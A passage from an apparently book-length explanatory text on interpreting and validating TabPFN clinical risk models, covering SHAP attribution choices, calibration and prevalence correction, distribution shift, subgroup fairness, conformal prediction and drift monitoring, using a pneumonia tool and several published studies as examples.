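The number of subsets is also a problem, because twelve variables have 4,096 and thirty have about a billion. Most software therefore takes a sample. Kernel SHAP evaluates randomly chosen subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the results. Permutation SHAP, according to the SHAP package's documentation, adds the variables in a random order and then in the reverse order. One pass in each direction gives exact values if variables interact only in pairs, as in the lactate example. More complicated interactions need many orders.

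A manufacturer also has to choose which number to explain. The pneumonia tool's network returned 27%, and a later correction changed this to the 22% shown on the screen. If the explanation covers only the network, a doctor who adds up its bars will get 27% instead of 22%.

### Deleting a column or filling in a value

For most models, the only practical way for an explainer to remove a variable is to keep the trained model and replace the patient's value with a fixed typical value or with values from other patients. The alternative is to train a new model without the variable, but doing this for every combination of twelve columns would take thousands of models.

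TabPFN makes it practical to leave variables out instead of filling in their values, because it does no task-specific training. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) used this to adapt Kernel SHAP to the first version of TabPFN in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*. For each subset of variables, their software deletes the other columns from both the context table and the patient's row, then runs the network again. They call this exact retraining, because filling in values only approximates what a model trained without those columns would predict.

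Deleting the variable shows how the prediction would change if the hospital had never recorded it for anyone, while filling in an ordinary value shows how the existing tool's prediction would change if this patient had that value.

Suppose urea and creatinine, two blood tests of kidney function, are perfectly correlated in the context table, and TabPFN happens to use only urea when both are present. The patient has high values of both.

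| | Filling in | Deleting columns |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither variable | 10% | 10% |
| Risk with urea only | 30% | 30% |
| Risk with creatinine only | 10% | 30% |
| Risk with both | 30% | 30% |
| Points credited to urea | 20 | 10 |
| Points credited to creatinine | 0 | 10 |

When urea is deleted, the network uses the same pattern in creatinine and again predicts 30%. If urea is instead filled in with a normal value, the network still relies on it and bases its prediction on that value. Both charts are arithmetically correct. An auditor who wants to know which column the tool depends on, perhaps because one laboratory's urea results are unreliable, needs the chart made by filling in values. A researcher asking which measurements carry information about the outcome needs something closer to the chart made by deleting columns.

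shapiq's *Explaining TabPFN*, the guide to an open-source library that implements deletion, describes the method as faithful to the model. That is only partly right. Each deletion creates a different predictor, so an exact explanation over twelve columns combines results from 4,096 predictors, only one of which the hospital uses. Filling in does question the predictor in use, but it can question it about patients who could not exist, such as one with failing kidneys by creatinine and healthy ones by urea. The same guide warns that such inputs can mislead the model.

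If a developer supplies neither a baseline prediction nor separate test patients, shapiq's TabPFN explainer by default sets aside the last 20% of the records to calculate the baseline and uses only the first 80% as context. For the pneumonia tool, the chart would then explain a predictor built on 640 patients instead of 800. If the manufacturer had sorted the table by hospital, most or all of one hospital's patients might be missing from those 640.

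### Tests with correlated and blank variables

Olsen and Christensen combine the two approaches. They delete columns as Rundel and colleagues do, but have TabPFN use the remaining columns to predict the original model's output instead of the patients' outcomes. This method works for any model and estimates its average prediction for patients with the same values in those columns. It still credits a variable that the model ignores, such as creatinine in the table above, if that variable reveals the value of one the model uses.

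The two methods were compared on real datasets with different degrees of correlation. Each method was scored by the squared gap between the model's full prediction and the estimate from each subset of variables. Lower is better, though the score cannot reach zero because a subset carries less information. On seven measurements of shellfish, with an average correlation of 0.89, filling in values as if the variables were independent scored 8.68 and deleting columns scored about 1.14. On a diabetes dataset with an average correlation of 0.35, the scores were 0.196 and 0.125. On wine data, with a correlation of 0.20, the two methods tied. In these datasets, assuming independence did more harm when the variables were more correlated, which matters in medicine because blood tests that respond to the same illness are often strongly correlated.

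An easy shortcut that relies on TabPFN accepting missing values did badly when Olsen and Christensen tested it. They left the context table unchanged and marked the patient's other variables as missing. On the diabetes data, version 2.5 with its default weights and eight averaged passes had an error of 0.449, more than twice the error from ignoring the correlations. They suspect that the artificial training tables contained too few cases in which whole columns were missing. Results improved a lot when they added examples with the same gaps to the context table. A doctor who blanks a field on the web form to see how the risk changes relies on the same mechanism, though with one gap instead of many.

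Values missing from the original record mislead readers in a different way. Nobody ordered a lactate test for the woman with pneumonia. If the tool passes the missing value to TabPFN and the chart shows "lactate: −3 points", the bar means that patients without the test tended to do well, but a hurried reader will think her lactate was normal. If the manufacturer fills in an estimate beforehand, the bar describes that estimate rather than a laboratory measurement.

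### Faster explanations

Rundel and colleagues presented deletion as needing less computation than filling in. By their formulas, it does when a researcher explains hundreds of patients at once and fills each gap with several sampled values. For a single patient at the bedside, with 800 context records, 128 subsets and one fixed value for each gap, the same formulas imply that filling in needs less than a hundredth of the computation that deletion does, provided that the software processes the context table only once.

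Newer software processes the table once and reuses the stored results for every altered version of the patient. Deletion changes the table each time, so it can't reuse them. In its report on TabPFN-3, Prior Labs put the saving for SHAP at several orders of magnitude. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the report on a version released in September, found that a stored-context prediction for one patient took the same time as with version 3, even though the newer version had roughly four times as many weights. A faster variant took about a third of that time.

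The supplier, Prior Labs, has changed its advice accordingly. Its current guide, *Interpretability*, recommends filling in removed variables and keeps Rundel and colleagues' much slower method as an option for people who specifically want it. By default, the recommended explainer fills each removed variable with one fixed value. Drawing several realistic values instead takes 50 to 100 times as long and, according to the guide, gains little for TabPFN. Olsen and Christensen's tests give some reason to doubt that the gain is small when variables are highly correlated, though they did not test this explainer. A manufacturer that updates its software and follows the new advice may change what its charts measure without noticing.

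For 10 to 20 variables, the guide suggests sampling 128 to 512 subsets, and more if the chart changes between runs. With stored context, a tool with twelve variables could evaluate all 4,096 subsets. That would eliminate the sampling error, but it would still be unclear what it means for a variable to be "removed".

Sena and Azevedo avoid the repeated runs. During training, they penalise their model when its built-in contributions differ from Shapley values, so each prediction comes with its explanation. On 14 datasets with few variables, explanations took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 610 seconds for Kernel SHAP, and the contributions accounted for 96% of the variation in Kernel SHAP's values. Without the penalty, contributions from the same architecture accounted for only 18%, although they still added up exactly to the model's score. Contributions that add up correctly may therefore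 still differ greatly from Shapley values.

### SHAP in a study of kidney injury

*Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a clinical paper that uses these charts. The researchers used TabPFN to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from data available when patients entered a Chinese hospital. Of 44,324 patients, 5,168 developed it. The researchers gave TabPFN a sample of 10,000 patients, the row limit of v2, and compared it with seven conventional models. Its AUROC was 0.953 on held-out patients from the same hospital and 0.859 on patients from MIMIC-IV, an American hospital database, after the researchers rebuilt the model with the variables that both sources had.

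The paper's title calls the model interpretable, but the interpretability consists of SHAP plots. Xu and colleagues used permutation SHAP for TabPFN and the ordinary SHAP package for the other models. They counted a variable as a consensus predictor if it ranked in the top ten for at least four of the eight models. Seven variables qualified, including creatinine and eGFR (estimated glomerular filtration rate, a measure of kidney function). Four of the eight models used gradient boosting, so a variable could have qualified on their rankings alone, even if TabPFN barely used it. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.92.

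The plots show that, in these patients and relative to the chosen background values, certain columns moved the models' predictions more than others. Xu and colleagues add that SHAP values describe associations within the model, not biological causes. Readers could still misinterpret the plots in several ways.

Patients who went on to have kidney injury had a higher median eGFR, a measure of kidney function, on admission than those who did not (98 compared with 82). A chart of average importance can place eGFR near the top without showing whether high or low values raise the predicted risk, so a reader might assume either. Part of the difference in medians probably comes from the definition of the outcome. A patient admitted with a creatinine of 40 µmol/L meets it by reaching 60 within a week, while one admitted at 100 has to reach 150 within a week or 126.5 within two days. Xu and colleagues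 acknowledge that this rule may explain some of the difference. The middle half of the injured patients also spanned a much wider range of eGFR, from 55 to 148 compared with 68 to 102, so both low and high values may carry risk, which a chart of average importance cannot show either.

The two kidney variables also overlap, because laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, usually with age and sex. An explainer that replaces one and leaves the other gives the model a combination of values that no patient could have, so the relative heights of the two bars mean very little.

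Operations are harder to interpret. In the injured group, 24% of patients had an operation, compared with 37% of the others. Surgery can harm the kidneys, so operations are unlikely to have protected these patients. The difference probably arises because surgeons operate on people who are well enough, many of whom come in for planned procedures. The predictors were supposed to come from the 24 hours before admission, but it is hard to believe that over a third of the uninjured group had an operation in that window. The column may instead record past surgery or surgery during the stay, and a SHAP bar would not show which. If it records surgery during the stay, the model used information from after the prediction.

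A beneficial treatment can even appear harmful. Suppose that 80 of 100 severely ill patients receive a drug, and that 40% of those 80 go to intensive care, compared with 50% of the 20 untreated patients. Of 100 milder cases, 10 receive the drug, and 10% of those 10 go to intensive care, compared with 20% of the 90 untreated patients. The drug lowers the risk by ten points in each group. But with the groups combined, 33 of 90 treated patients go to intensive care (37%), compared with 28 of 110 untreated patients (25%). If the table has a column for the drug but none for severity, an accurate model will give treated patients the higher risk, and the chart will show the drug adding about six points to their predicted risk. A doctor who followed the chart as advice would withhold a drug that works. Adding a severity column helps only to the extent that it records what the prescribing doctors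 saw.

Xu and colleagues suggest that their model's explanations might encourage doctors to review medicines that can damage the kidneys. That may be sensible for any high-risk patient, but the chart cannot identify a medicine to review because the model does not include drugs.

They dropped variables with more than 15% of values missing and estimated the remaining missing values from the other variables. In MIMIC-IV, 27% of the 40,960 eligible patients had kidney injury, compared with 51% of the 3,850 patients with at most four missing variables. How much data a patient was missing therefore carried information about risk. Once the software had filled the gaps, no chart could show how much the prediction depended on which tests a doctor had ordered.

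### What it means when two models agree

An auditor might feel safer with TabPFN if its explanations matched those of an older model. Shaktah and colleagues compared SHAP rankings for TabPFN-2.5 and the boosting models on one of their twelve tasks, predicting cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart. TabPFN and each boosting model typically shared 7 to 10 of their top 20 variables. Rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings and gives the highest places the most weight, was about 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

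This overlap is far more than chance would produce. If the task had about as many variables as the study's widest table, which had 1,877, two random lists of 20 would share 0.2 variables on average. Shaktah and colleagues infer that the models drew on much the same signals, and that TabPFN offered no consistent benefit for discovering important variables or auditing the model. But 10 to 13 of the 20 variables on each list were missing from the other. Whether the lists count as similar depends on how much a single model's list changes when the analysis is repeated on different patients, and these rankings came from at most 20 test patients.

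The researchers averaged the size of each variable's contribution and ignored its sign, so two models could rank age equally high even if one treated it as raising risk and the other as lowering it. They also explained the predicted class. If this means the class itself rather than its probability, a variable that raised a patient's risk from 10% to 40% would be scored as contributing nothing when the prediction stayed "no".

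Agreement between models about which columns matter is weak evidence that those columns are good reasons for a prediction, because models trained on the same table will learn the same mistakes in it. If a hospital entered a diagnosis code only after confirming amyloidosis, every model would rank the code highly and their rankings would overlap more. Disagreement doesn't prove a fault either, since two models can reach the same predictions from different columns.

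### False reassurance and the developers' reply

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a well-known case against such explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They accept that explanation methods can help describe how a model behaves in general. But a clinician wants to know whether to trust the prediction for a particular patient, and she cannot learn that from the explanation. She has to decide for herself whether the highlighted variables make sense, and people easily come up with reasons why they do. As Rudin also warned, the explanation may misdescribe the model, and the clinician cannot check. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation. Xu and colleagues cite their paper twice, once for the complaint that black-box models limit interpretability and once for the warning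 that SHAP values are not causal.

The Shapley formula supports the objection because it uses the model's predictions and not what happened to the patient. The bars add up whether or not the prediction is right. If the pneumonia tool's context table contained many mislabelled patients, the woman's chart could still show respiratory rate, urea and oxygen saturation at the top, as a doctor would expect. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of explainability in clinical decision support, adds that clinicians may mistake the associations for causes, and cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to spot.

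One reply to this objection is that explanations are useful to developers. Rundel and colleagues give two purposes for their methods, debugging and winning acceptance by fostering trust, and the objection applies to the second. A developer looking for bugs is in a much better position than a clinician because she has hundreds of patients with known outcomes, can ask the hospital what a column means, and can change the table and run the model again. In the kidney study, a high bar for surgery in the explanation should prompt her to check when the hospital records operations.

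Developers can also use methods that take the outcome into account. Leave-one-covariate-out, which Rundel and colleagues adapted to TabPFN, deletes a column and measures how much the errors grow across many patients. If they don't grow, the column adds nothing that the others lack, and a developer who doubts what the variable means can drop it. The influence scores by Benihaddadene and colleagues do something similar for rows. Older methods of tracing influence either rely on changes to a model's weights, which TabPFN never makes, or need an enormous number of repeated runs.

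This reply is sound, but it covers only faults that look odd. A hospital habit that affects predictions through a clinically plausible variable such as eGFR raises no suspicion, and an attribution chart has no bar for a medicine missing from the table. Prior Labs goes further in its guide, arguing that TabPFN's attributions reflect genuine patterns because the model learned from artificial tables and doesn't overfit to individual records. That conclusion does not follow, and even a genuine pattern in the table, such as ordering lactate only for very sick patients, may be absent at the next hospital.

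At the bedside, a chart can still expose a data-entry error. If a nurse types a respiratory rate of 82 instead of 28, that variable may get a very large bar, and the doctor may notice. A list of the entered values with the unusual ones marked would catch the same mistake without suggesting that the rest of the prediction is sound.

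## When one patient's predicted risk can be relied on

The predicted risk of 22% for the woman with pneumonia may be wrong even if the chart shows that every value was entered correctly. A tool is reliable on average if its predicted percentages match how often the outcome occurs across all its patients. It is reliable in a subgroup, such as patients with chronic lung disease, if the percentages also match within that group. Reliability for one patient is harder to define.

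Suppose the pneumonia tool gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of going to intensive care, and 20 of them go. The prediction is correct on average. But if 50 of the patients have chronic lung disease, and 15 of them go compared with 5 of the other 50, then 20% is too low for the patients with lung disease, whose risk is 30%, and too high for the others, whose risk is 10%.

Nobody can test a single patient's predicted risk directly, because she either goes to intensive care or doesn't. Dividing patients into ever narrower groups doesn't solve this, since her group soon contains only her. In practice, her predicted risk of 22% can be relied on when there are grounds to think that the tool is calibrated among patients who resemble her in the ways that matter, and that nothing in her record or at her hospital makes her an exception.

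### Good ranking, wrong percentages

A good AUROC gives no such grounds, because it depends only on the order of the risks. *Development and validation of a machine learning model for sperm DNA fragmentation* contains a striking example. The model, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.945 in 290 men from a second centre. To check calibration, researchers commonly fit a line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of the predicted and actual risks:

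log-odds of actual risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk

Perfect calibration gives an intercept (a) of 0 and a slope (b) of 1. Here the intercept was −0.196 and the slope was 2.196. If both numbers come from the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to an actual risk of about 11%, and a predicted risk of 70% to about 84%.

TabPFN often does better than this. In the kidney injury study, Xu and colleagues found a slope close to 1 and an intercept near 0 on held-out patients from the same hospital. On one hospital dataset in *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, TabPFN had a Brier score of 0.124, compared with 0.134 for both logistic regression and CatBoost. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), which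 tests columns computed from images and text, TabPFN had the best average rank on both calibration measures. These results are consistent with how the network was trained, with a penalty that rises steeply for confident mistakes.

Good calibration at one hospital may not carry over to another. *Prognostic prediction of pulmonary neuroendocrine carcinoma using a transformer-based artificial intelligence model* reports that calibration was acceptable for most models on internal patients but noticeably poor in the external cohort. The researchers suggest this may be because the external cohort was larger, but a larger sample only makes poor calibration easier to detect.

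### How the context table sets the percentages

TabPFN's probabilities depend on how common the outcome is in the context table. If a manufacturer added several hundred intensive-care patients to the pneumonia table, the woman's predicted risk would rise even though nothing about her had changed. In version 3 this dependence is almost direct, because the output is a weighted proportion of context patients who had the outcome.

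When an outcome is rare, researchers often increase its share of the training data. One method, SMOTE, creates synthetic patients with the outcome by interpolating between real ones. *A TabPFN-based prediction system for refractive error and dry eye comorbidity* used SMOTE on its training set and reports a cross-validated AUROC of 0.990 with the synthetic patients and 0.97 without them. Unless a later step corrects for the change, risks computed from the rebalanced data apply to a population in which the condition is much more common than in the clinic.

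Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Utilizing prior-data-fitted networks and in-context learning*, give an example of what rebalancing does. They used TabPFN to predict symptomatic bleeding in the brain after doctors had removed the clot causing a stroke. They developed the model on data from 661 patients, of whom 60 (9.1%) had such a bleed, and tested it on 261 patients from another hospital, of whom 20 did.

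The study tested TabPFN with and without the setting "balance_probabilities". This setting divides the predicted probability of each outcome by that outcome's share of the context table, then rescales the results to add up to one. It does not change the table itself. Because 9.1% of the patients bled, the setting multiplies everyone's odds of a bleed by about ten, so a risk of 9% becomes 50%.

| External test | Without rebalancing | With rebalancing |
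|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.955 | 0.954 |
| Bleeds flagged, of 20 | 15 | 18 |
| False alarms among 241 patients without a bleed | 12 | 40 |
| Share of positive predictions that were right | 0.556 | 0.31 |

The counts follow from the published rates. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number keeps the patients in the same order, which is why the AUROC hardly moved. But many more patients now exceeded the cut-off, so the model caught three more bleeds and raised 28 more false alarms. That may well be worthwhile, but a manufacturer could get much the same result by lowering the cut-off, without changing what the percentages on the screen mean.

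The percentages matter here because Li and colleagues suggest that doctors might delay aspirin or clopidogrel by a day or two in high-risk patients. They warn that TabPFN may overestimate risk in patients who are unlikely to bleed, and that such a delay could harm them. They also advise caution about the exact probability, because the calibration curve was unstable with so few bleeds. The external Brier score of 0.051 is less impressive than it looks, because giving every patient the same risk of 7.7% would score 0.071.

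If a developer knows how common the outcome is in the context table and at the hospital, there is a simple correction:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (hospital odds ÷ context odds)

Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for a patient at a hospital where 5% of patients have the outcome, but half the patients in the model's context table had it. The predicted odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying them by the hospital odds (0.05/0.95, or 0.053) and dividing by the context odds (0.50/0.50, or 1) gives adjusted odds of 0.023, which is a risk of about 2%.

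The same thing happens on a smaller scale without deliberate rebalancing. In the pneumonia tool's context table, 15% of patients needed intensive care. At a hospital where only 5% do, the woman's predicted risk of 22% would become about 8%, and the tool would no longer flag her.

The formula assumes that only the prevalence differs between the two hospitals, so that patients who need intensive care have the same mix of symptoms and test results in both, and so do patients who don't. This assumption fails if, for example, the second hospital has a respiratory ward that takes the moderately ill, because its intensive-care patients would then be fewer and sicker than those in the table. A hospital with several hundred recent patients of its own can instead fit a new calibration curve, which relies less on the assumption.

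### Failures that give no warning

TabPFN returns a probability for any row with the right columns, even when the context table contains nothing relevant to that patient. If none of the 800 pneumonia patients in the table is receiving chemotherapy, TabPFN still predicts a risk for a chemotherapy patient, but bases it on people whose immune systems work normally.

Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine models, including TabPFN v2, 2.5, 2.6 and 3, on people unlike those in the context. One task was to predict raised blood lead in children, where the children in the context and those in the test set differed in household poverty. They report that AUROC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 across the three datasets, with the largest losses on the lead data.

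The drops are modest, but Loza and colleagues measured only AUROC, so the predicted percentages may have worsened more than the ranking did. In one of the datasets, the main difference was how common the outcome was, which has little effect on AUROC. They did not include boosted trees for comparison. They also wrongly classify TabPFN v2 as pretrained on real data, so their comparison of pretraining methods is weak evidence.

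When a registry is very large, the choice of context patients can make predictions less accurate. Some software picks a small set of similar records for each new patient. Pham and colleagues point out that these neighbours may be mathematically close without being clinically comparable, and that most will lack a rare outcome. On one task from a private hospital dataset, AUROC was 0.706 with nearest neighbours as context and 0.828 with ordinary TabPFN. Using a similarity measure trained for the task raised the nearest-neighbour AUROC to 0.843.

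A change in laboratory methods is harder to notice. If a new analyser reads creatinine 15% higher than the old one, every result still looks plausible, but patients' kidney function seems slightly worse than it is. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested a much harsher change by adding an artificial column whose link to the outcome in the training data was reversed in the test data. On a heart disease dataset, TabPFN was still right 87% of the time, compared with 49% for logistic regression. On a dataset of law students, it was right only 21% of the time, compared with 56% for a random forest. TabPFN's resistance to such changes therefore depends on the dataset, so a manufacturer can't assume it.

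The meaning of a missing value can change too. If a hospital starts testing everyone with pneumonia for lactate, a model that had learned to associate a recorded lactate with severe illness may overestimate the risk of patients who are fairly well, although nothing in any single record looks wrong.

Mislabelled records are worse, because the usual checks rely on the same labels. Suppose 150 of the 800 pneumonia patients needed intensive care, but 30 of them stayed on a ward because no intensive care bed was free. The table records those 30 as not needing it. If beds ran out roughly at random, the predicted risks would be about a fifth too low. A calibration test at the same hospitals would miss the error, because its records would also label such patients as not needing intensive care. Only someone who knows how the hospitals made their labels is likely to find it.

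### Groups with few examples

If 16 of the 800 patients are on dialysis and two of those 16 needed intensive care, the model will base a dialysis patient's predicted risk largely on patients who are not on dialysis. The developer also can't check that prediction properly, because the observed rate of 12.5% (two out of 16) has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 38%.

Sometimes a group is small because its members were less likely to be included in the data. Liu and colleagues imitated this by removing 70% of the women with high cholesterol from the heart dataset, as if they had been reluctant to see a doctor. They measured the equalised odds gap, which is the larger of the differences between groups in sensitivity (the share of true cases the model catches) and in false alarm rate. TabPFN's gap was 0.08, compared with 0.04 with an unbiased sample of the same size. The 0.08 gap was still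 the smallest of any model they tested on that dataset. On a census income dataset with a similar bias, TabPFN's gap was 0.34, about the same as for conventional models.

The researchers conclude that pretraining on causal graphs improves fairness little or not at all when people are missing from the data for a reason. This is plausible, since no prior can supply data on the patients who stayed away. The heart results are less reliable than they look, however. The dataset is listed with 303 patients and the biased samples with 500 rows, so some patients appear more than once unless the researchers used a larger version. Repeated patients would help explain the 97% accuracy.

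A manufacturer can influence group differences by changing only the context table. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tried several ways of doing this with TabPFN v2 and two other models. The method that consistently reduced these differences was to favour context examples whose protected attribute, such as sex, was hard to predict from the other columns. It had little effect on accuracy.

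Changing the pretraining has reduced accuracy more. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares several fairness-trained models with TabPFN 2.5 on 12 tasks. One of the milder versions narrowed three measures of group difference by 39% to 50%, and its accuracy was 5.2% lower. The strongest narrowed them by 84% to 89%, with accuracy 10.7% lower. Under demographic parity, one of the three measures, a model should flag the same share of every group, which is a strange goal in medicine if one group has more of the disease.

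A large gap can also come from the threshold, whatever the model. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that, with one threshold for everyone, sensitivity differed between age bands by 0.597 for an explainable boosting machine, which people can inspect, and by 0.591 for XGBoost. Younger people with heart disease often have a low predicted risk, so a single threshold will miss them even if that risk is correct. Separate thresholds cut the inspectable model's gap to 0.073, but its specificity, the share of healthy people it left unflagged, fell from 0.684 to 0.559, and the chance that a flagged person was ill varied more between ages.

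Having the same sensitivity in every patient group and having a percentage mean the same thing in every group are different goals, and they can conflict when the groups differ in risk. For a tool that displays "22%", calibration within each group is the more basic requirement, because the doctor reads the number as a risk.

### Spread across repeated predictions

A predicted probability doesn't show how reliable it is. A predicted risk of 50% may rest on hundreds of similar patients, half of whom had the outcome, while a predicted risk of 2% may be little more than a guess. A developer needs some other signal to tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

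The check that needs the least computation is to look at the spread across repeated predictions, such as the several passes that TabPFN averages by default. If the woman's predicted risk ranges only from 21% to 23% over these passes, it depends little on column order. A stronger test is to draw a new context table at random from the same 800 patients, with some repeated and others left out, and predict her risk again. This shows how much her predicted risk depends on which patients were included.

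Neither kind of spread can reveal a fault that all the runs share. If the laboratory has changed its analyser or the labels are biased, every repeat will be wrong in the same direction. A narrow spread may just mean that the network extrapolates consistently.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible outcomes, or a range for a numerical outcome, with a guarantee about how often it contains the truth. De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, used a common version of it, which would work like this for the pneumonia tool with a target of 90%:

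1. The manufacturer holds back 100 patients with known outcomes who are not in the context table.
2. For each one, it computes a score: 1 minus the probability that the tool gave to what actually happened.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 91st smallest, because 101 × 0.9 is 90.9, rounded up. Suppose this is 0.70.
4. For a new patient, it keeps every outcome whose score would be at most 0.70, meaning every outcome with a probability of at least 30%.

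A patient with a 40% risk gets both outcomes, which amounts to "uncertain". The woman, at 22%, gets only "no intensive care".

The set contains the true outcome with a probability of at least 90%, even if the model is poor, provided that the new patient and the 100 held-back patients are exchangeable. Roughly, this means that they were drawn from the same population in the same way. A new analyser or a different hospital breaks this condition, so the guarantee no longer holds in the situations where a doctor would most want it.

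The coverage guarantee is also an average over patients and over possible choices of the 100 held-back patients. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) gives the distribution of the actual coverage in an ideal case. With 100 held-back patients and a 90% target, coverage would usually lie between about 84% and 95%. The paper also cites a proof that, without further assumptions, an exact guarantee for every patient is generally impossible unless the prediction sets are too wide to be useful.

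Averages are especially misleading when the outcome is rare. Of 100 pneumonia patients, about 15 need intensive care. The tool may be wrong about ten patients and still meet its target, and all ten could be among those 15. For example, the tool flags the woman for review because her predicted risk is above the 20% threshold, yet her conformal set contains only "won't need intensive care". A manufacturer can compute a separate limit for each outcome, which gives patients who need intensive care their own guarantee, but only about 15 of the 100 held-back patients would then be available to set their limit.

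Prediction ranges can miss their target for subgroups in the same way. In *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk*, Felizzi (2026) used TabPFN v2 to predict HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, in a US health survey. The ranges were meant to contain the true value for 90% of people. They did so for 88.4% of the 276 people in the test set, but for only 71.9% of the Mexican American participants. That group probably had just under 60 people, so its figure is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. Felizzi suggests calibrating the ranges separately for each group, which requires enough patients from each.

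De Melo Costa and colleagues tested whether small, confident prediction sets are as reliable as large ones. They grouped cases by set size and recorded the coverage of the worst group. Over 112 datasets, this averaged 0.49 to 0.52 for four tabular foundation models and 0.53 to 0.54 for three kinds of boosted tree, although the foundation models had the higher AUROC. The difference is small, and a worst-group score can depend on a few cases. On 20 artificial datasets with noisy data and poorly separated outcomes, the difference was much larger, at 0.61 against 0.84. Such noisy data are common in medicine, so the result is a reason to check confident predictions separately.

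Holding patients back for calibration also leaves fewer for the model to use as context. Park and colleagues gave TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 a fixed budget of 1,536 labelled records for predicting numerical outcomes. Using 512 as context and 1,024 for calibration brought coverage closer to the target than using all of them as context without calibration. In further tests, moving records from context to calibration made coverage more accurate but predictions less accurate. That loss of accuracy would matter to a manufacturer with only 800 patients.

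### Out-of-distribution scores and internal geometry

An out-of-distribution score measures how far new data lie from the data the model has been given, for example by the distance to the nearest context patients. It can catch a creatinine value entered in the wrong units. It will probably miss an analyser that reads 15% high, and it can't detect a change in outcomes among patients whose measurements look the same as before.

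Such scores also raise alarms about harmless differences. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces a monitor for TabPFN 2.5 and TabICLv2 and compares it with 15 of these scores on 14 datasets. The monitor takes a batch of 128 new cases and briefly retrains the network's output layers to change their original predictions on that batch while still predicting a set of known cases correctly. If the network can easily do both, the new cases probably differ from the known ones, and the monitor raises an alarm. It then restores the original weights.

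Two of the datasets were ordinary tables of patients. On heart disease data, where accuracy had fallen by 15.6 percentage points, the monitor raised an alarm for 71% of the batches. On hospital readmissions in diabetes, where accuracy had risen slightly, it raised a false alarm for 92% of batches with TabPFN. A common distance measure flagged every batch in both datasets, so all its diabetes alarms were false. A much simpler score, based on how confident the predictions were, did better on these two tables. It flagged 74% of the heart batches and had a false alarm rate of 36%, but it did badly on some of the other datasets.

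Nguyen and colleagues say their monitor does not cover changes in prevalence alone, changes in the relation between measurements and outcomes, or engineering errors. It also judges batches, not individual patients. They tried an earlier TabPFN variant trained on artificial tables that drift over time, and every harmful shift in their collection remained harmful. Including drift in the prior, as version 3 does, therefore does not remove the need for monitoring.

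Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, looked inside the network for signs that its predictions were unreliable. They treated the numbers that TabPFN v2 computes for each case as a point in space, linked each point to its nearest neighbours, and tracked how clusters formed and broke up through the twelve layers. They used artificial data with known true probabilities, so they could measure the error in TabPFN's estimates.

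On points arranged around a distorted circle, more fragmentation was associated with larger errors, with a rank correlation of 0.92 over 45 runs. Across six shapes and 180 runs, the correlation was 0.51. For one shape, a knot, more fragmentation was associated with fewer wrong predictions. Hu and Ghelichi had made the tasks harder step by step, which would increase both fragmentation and error, so the correlations don't show that the method could identify the less reliable of two similar hospital tables. The method also rates a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the prediction for the woman with pneumonia is reliable.

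### When a tool should decline to predict

Some of these signals are good enough to justify withholding a prediction, though none is good enough to certify one. In the clearest cases, which need no statistics, the tool should decline to predict. One is when the patient is outside the group the tool was built for, which for the pneumonia tool would include a child or a patient already on a ventilator. The others are when a value is impossible or apparently in the wrong units, or when a measurement the prediction depends on is missing in a way the context table doesn't represent.

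A predicted risk may also be unreliable if the context table has too little data on similar patients. The manufacturer can set a limit in advance, for instance by blocking predictions for dialysis patients until the table contains enough of them to check calibration. If resampling the context table gives predicted risks from 12% to 35%, and the threshold for flagging is 20%, the tool has no firm basis for deciding whether to flag the patient. It could show the range and prompt a clinical assessment.

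If a monitor raises an alarm or the hospital replaces an analyser, the problem may affect the whole batch of predictions rather than one patient's, and the sensible step is to suspend the tool until someone has compared recent predictions with outcomes. Monitors raise many false alarms, and hospitals tend to ignore alarms after a run of harmless ones, so the manufacturer should decide beforehand who investigates and how quickly.

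Declining to predict can leave out many of the patients who most need help. Suppose a tool is used on 1,000 patients, of whom 150 need intensive care, and it declines to predict for the 100 most unusual. If 60 of the 150 are among them, the tool may look very accurate on the other 900 while giving no prediction for 40% of the patients who need intensive care. The tool may also decline mainly for one ethnic group or for people with rare diseases. Manufacturers should therefore report how often the tool declines, for whom, and what happened to those patients. The screen should show "no prediction available" and the reason, since a doctor could easily take a blank space to mean low risk.

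## How clinicians check a prediction and how often they catch errors

When a tool displays a prediction, a clinician is usually the last person who can stop an error from affecting the patient. She can check four things.

| Check | Question | What she needs | Possible with an opaque model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Are the values right? | The values the tool used, and the patient's record | Yes |
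| Patient | Does he resemble the patients in the tool's tests? | A description of those patients | Yes, if the manufacturer provides one |
| Output | Does the risk fit the clinical picture? | Her own examination | Yes |
| Reasoning | Does the model get from the inputs to the risk for good reasons? | The model's calculation | Mostly not |

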